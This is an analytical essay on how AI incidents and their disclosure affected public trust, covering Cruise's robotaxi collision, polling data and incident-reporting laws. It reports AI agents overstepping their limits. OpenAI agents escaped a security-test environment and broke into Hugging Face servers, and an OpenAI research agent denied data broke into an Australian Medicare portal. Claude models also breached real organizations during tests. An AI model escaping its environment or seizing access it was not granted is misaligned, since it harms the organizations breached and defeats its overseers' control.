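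### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met regulators the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, later said Cruise had shown it a video that ended at the car's first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

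The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing the danger to the public and how Cruise had represented the safety of its cars. Cruise then stopped its driverless rides across the country and never restarted them. Its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports to the federal road-safety agency, and another $500,000 after admitting it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

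The DMV gave the company's incomplete account of the collision as one of its reasons for the suspension. There is weaker evidence that the incomplete account also ended the service. The service ended 14 months after the collision, and General Motors blamed the time and money the business would need and the growing competition.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when a large group of agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

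The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later. By then, according to Tom's Hardware, ten days had passed since the attack began.

Part of that delay occurred because OpenAI didn't know that its own agents had carried out the attack. According to OpenAI's account, summarized in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company was still unaware of this when it contacted Hugging Face on July 16. It made the connection on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials that its agents had taken and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI went public a day later.

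OpenAI was much slower to explain what had happened. By July 24, executives at other AI companies were demanding details, and OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions at a media event, according to Fortune (2026). Five days later, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts. OpenAI published its full 38-page report on August 26. MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that the security company CrowdStrike and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, took part in the investigation.

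The full report made OpenAI look worse than the bullet points had. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the report's finding that in late May an OpenAI team had seen models reaching the open internet from their test environment, and that an alert in June hadn't stopped the testing. A company that expects such headlines has a reason to publish as little as it can, but readers have more reason to believe an account that includes embarrassing facts and that outsiders helped to check.

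Officials continued to pursue the matter after the report. In September, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). On November 16, California's attorney general sued the company. The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair-competition law, and seeks secure test environments and $2,500 for each violation (Engadget, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

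The complaint's most damaging allegation is that OpenAI disclosed only about a third of the times it lost control of agents in testing. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that there were more than 80 such cases and that it had made only 27 public. No court has tested this claim, and many of the cases may have been trivial. If the figures are right, a company that had 40 such cases and published them all would have looked less safe than OpenAI, despite having fewer than half as many.

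### The Australian Medicare portal

Another OpenAI incident happened before the Hugging Face attack, but the public learned of it much later. An agent researching medical spending couldn't get the data it needed from one Australian agency, so it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved statistics that weren't public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

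Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The account of the September 1 meeting comes from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by the Guardian.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
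| September 1 | OpenAI's chief executive meets Australia's deputy prime minister, and nobody mentions it |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a government inbox for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | Government staff see the email in a daily check |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a security weakness |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office finds out |

News of the break-in took about 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the break-in and another 29 to tell Australia. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the government called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". That is fair, but the government's own officials also took nine days to pass the warning upwards.

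In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary committee and said the company had much to do to rebuild Australians' trust. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, he said staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter, so they had written to technical staff. He said OpenAI would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours.

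Experiments on trust repair suggest that people respond better to a change like this than to a promise alone, and here outsiders could check the 48 hours. But a smaller error at the same hearing may have undone some of the benefit. When asked whether staff had used AI to write the September 10 email, Kwon said he didn't think so and offered to check. Days later, the Guardian reported that staff had used AI for parts of the email, although people had reviewed the final version.

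### Anthropic's disclosure

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI named itself, Anthropic announced that its models had done something similar. Anadolu Agency reported that three Claude models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organizations during badly configured security tests dating back to April. Meta made a similar admission in the following weeks, according to Axios.

Anthropic announced these break-ins itself, but only after OpenAI's case had made such tests a public issue. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar break-ins at Australian government sites. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company was searching its own records.

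| Incident | Who disclosed it first | Time from event to disclosure | What was missing at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's collision | Cruise, to regulators | 1 day | The dragging |
| Hugging Face | The victim | 5 days, or 10 until OpenAI named itself | Who was responsible, and the earlier warnings |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, to a government agency | 83 days | Nothing major that has since emerged |
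| Claude test break-ins | Anthropic, to the public | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | A fourth incident |

Cruise responded fastest and suffered the worst consequences, so speed is not enough if the account is incomplete. It would be rash to conclude much more from four cases. Cruise's car seriously injured someone, and the company needed a permit that regulators could revoke, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic needed no permit to run their tests.

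### What the polls asked

None of this shows what the public thought. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that recruited people at random. The table also includes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times) and a YouGov poll from *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Poll | Dates | People | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive |
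|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | August 14–16, 2025 | 1,128 | Whether AI's drawbacks for society outweigh its benefits | 36% | 25% |
| Annenberg | February 17–March 20, 2026 | 1,330 | AI's impact on the US over the next ten years | 42% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac | March 19–23, 2026 | 1,397 | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Bentley–Gallup | May 4–11, 2026 | 3,270 | Whether AI does more harm or more good | nearly 40% | 9% |
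| Pew | June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 | Whether more AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20, 2026 | 1,277 | AI's impact on society | 39% | 11% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 9–13, 2026 | 2,545 | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | 42% |

More people are negative than positive in every poll, but the percentages depend heavily on which answers are offered. Roser notes that many people choose a middle answer if they can. In Pew's survey, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited. Almost nobody is in the middle in the ABC/Post/Ipsos results, so both the positive and the negative shares are large. The negative share was 39% in Reuters/Ipsos's September poll and 57% in ABC/Post/Ipsos's three weeks later, but most of that gap probably comes from the questions rather than a change in opinion.

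YouGov's figures are weak evidence that people became more hopeful about AI, because they come from two different questions. In August 2025, 25% of people said AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In April 2026, 31% expected AI's effects on society to be very or somewhat positive (YouGov, 2026).

Only polls that repeat a question can show a trend. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September. The published 3-point margin of error applies to a single result. If August's sample was about the same size as September's, the margin for the difference is almost 4 points, so the true change could be between a fall of about one point and a rise of about seven. If opinion hadn't moved, chance would still produce a gap this large about 12% of the time. To detect a three-point change reliably,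 pollsters would need roughly 4,100 people in each poll.

September's figure was also the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but poll results vary by chance, so one could be the highest even if opinion hadn't changed. Even a real rise since August wouldn't reflect the initial shock of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had already named itself in connection with it in July.

### Whether the incidents turned people against AI

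The best long-running survey series, from Pew Research Center (2026), suggests that the main change came before any of these incidents. Pew has asked the same basic question since 2021, with a slightly different introduction in the first survey.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
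| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% |

In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, just after ChatGPT had introduced many people to the technology. Cruise's collision happened two months later, and concern was no higher the following August. Pew's last survey ended two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so its figures don't reflect any effect of the attack.

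In the Bentley–Gallup survey, the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, according to Semafor, and was close to half among people under 30. But interviewers finished in May, before the public knew about any of the 2026 incidents, so something else must have caused the rise.

Fear of job losses is an obvious possible explanation for public concern about AI, but Pew's figures don't fit it well either. Nearly eight in ten people in the Bentley–Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. In Pew's surveys, the share who expected fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, while overall concern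 rose by only one percentage point.

Data centers are also unpopular. About two-thirds of people in the October ABC/Post/Ipsos poll opposed new ones. Warnings from insiders reached a large audience in September, just before the Reuters/Ipsos poll. An Anthropic researcher had quit over the risk that AI could wipe out humanity, and 69% of the people polled had followed reports that leading AI developers wanted to slow down, according to The Straits Times. If opinion did worsen between August and September, the polls can't separate the effect of these warnings from that of the incidents, and such warnings often mention incidents.

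CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that in early October 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. This is the strongest evidence that the break-ins had no large effect on opinion, because any effect should have been clearest in this fear and the two polls fall on either side of all the 2026 incidents. The polls would miss a rise followed by a fall between them, but they show no sign of a lasting change.

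The incidents may instead have changed what people worry about. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Without earlier answers to the same question, we can't tell whether hacking would have come first in June.

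People keep using AI more. The share of Americans who say they use AI tools "often" rose from 17% in autumn 2025 to 24% in 2026, according to Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*. prorevnews' *Polls* (2026) describes, second-hand, a Pew survey in which 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although 40% expected AI to harm society and only 16% expected it to help. In Britain, King's College London found that 48% of people would rather avoid AI, but 43% expected to use it in future, compared with 26% who didn't.

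These results may be consistent with each other. Half of respondents in the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll said AI was good for them personally, while 42% said it was good for society. Someone whose chatbot writes decent emails has direct evidence about that chatbot but relies on the news for everything else about AI. So rising use doesn't show that the public has forgiven the companies, just as it didn't show that programmers trusted AI's code.

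Surveys about driverless cars come closer to a before-and-after test. AAA, the American drivers' organization, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The share who said yes rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Each survey included roughly 1,000 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. But fear also rose from 55% to 68% between early 2022 and early 2023 without a similarly well-known crash, and it was 66% in January 2024, three months after Cruise's collision. A fatal crash may well frighten people, but AAA's figures can't separate its effect from that of other news.

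A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, would do better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 people between June 16 and July 19, finishing two days before OpenAI named itself. If the center asked them the same questions again, it could compare those who had heard about the attack with those who hadn't. The comparison would still be imperfect because people who follow AI news probably differ from those who don't.

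### Whether one company's failure hurts the others

The national polls cover "AI" in general, so they can't show whether OpenAI's incidents made people trust Google less. Experiments suggest this could happen. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung), which reports on 13 studies with 3,724 participants, found that people generalize more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person. The researchers think this is because people see AI systems as more alike than humans are. However, the examples came from government services, and participants learned about the failures without the competing headlines and company statements that surround a real incident.

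Assuming that one developer's AI problem also affects others is sometimes reasonable. Someone who heard about the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July and guessed that other developers had the same problem would have been right, since Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar break-ins. The guess would be less reasonable if the fault came from one company's careless configuration.

The legal consequences have already spread beyond OpenAI. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that the campaign group Public Citizen and other non-profits jointly sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, asking for a halt to further AI development. Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026) reports that Australia's planned safety rules would cover every leading AI company that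 operates there. Governments would be unlikely to write rules for just one company, though, so the broad scope of these rules doesn't prove that they trust the others less.

Surveys also find distrust of AI companies in general. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain say they aren't fans of the AI giants. To show that distrust spills over from one company's incident to other companies, pollsters would need ratings of those other companies from before and after the incident.

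Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept carrying passengers in San Francisco after Cruise's 2023 collision, and it had a large fleet there by the power cut of December 2025. Regulators and riders evidently judged the two companies separately. It probably helped that people could tell the companies' cars apart, which is harder to do with two chatbots.

### Duties to report incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged in testimony in Australia that they could choose whether to tell the government about such break-ins, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law. The European Union, California and New York already have reporting laws, with different deadlines.

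| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general models | Developers of the most powerful models | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Companies that supply the systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and the most widespread harm | With the postponed high-risk rules, from December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
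| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Laws on reporting AI incidents have gaps. The Next Web reports that Europe's rules may not cover the unreleased OpenAI model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. California's law makes a loss of control over a model reportable if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is based on older laws about nuisance and unfair business practices.

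The deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. If New York's 72-hour deadline had run from August 12 in the Medicare case, Australia would have heard by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did, and a 15-day deadline would have meant hearing 14 days earlier. Neither would have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI hadn't noticed anything, so a duty to report is much more useful alongside a duty to monitor.

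On November 10, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare case, and it plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The prime minister described incident reporting as mandatory, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the text as saying only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, which would give them less reason to hide an incident. The government kept the review's findings secret, so Australians have to trust its account of the case.

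Nobody has yet shown that reporting duties raise public trust, and at first they could easily lower it. If a company that used to publish 27 of its 80 incidents has to publish them all, the public will see about three times as many failures from a system that is no worse than before, though the resulting loss of trust would still be warranted. Many reports will go to officials and never reach the public. California's will appear only in anonymized yearly summaries, which won't help anyone choose between two companies.

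A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee an honest report. Federal rules required Cruise to report its crashes in 2023, but its report on one crash omitted that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Those rules made the omission an offence, so prosecutors could make the company admit it.
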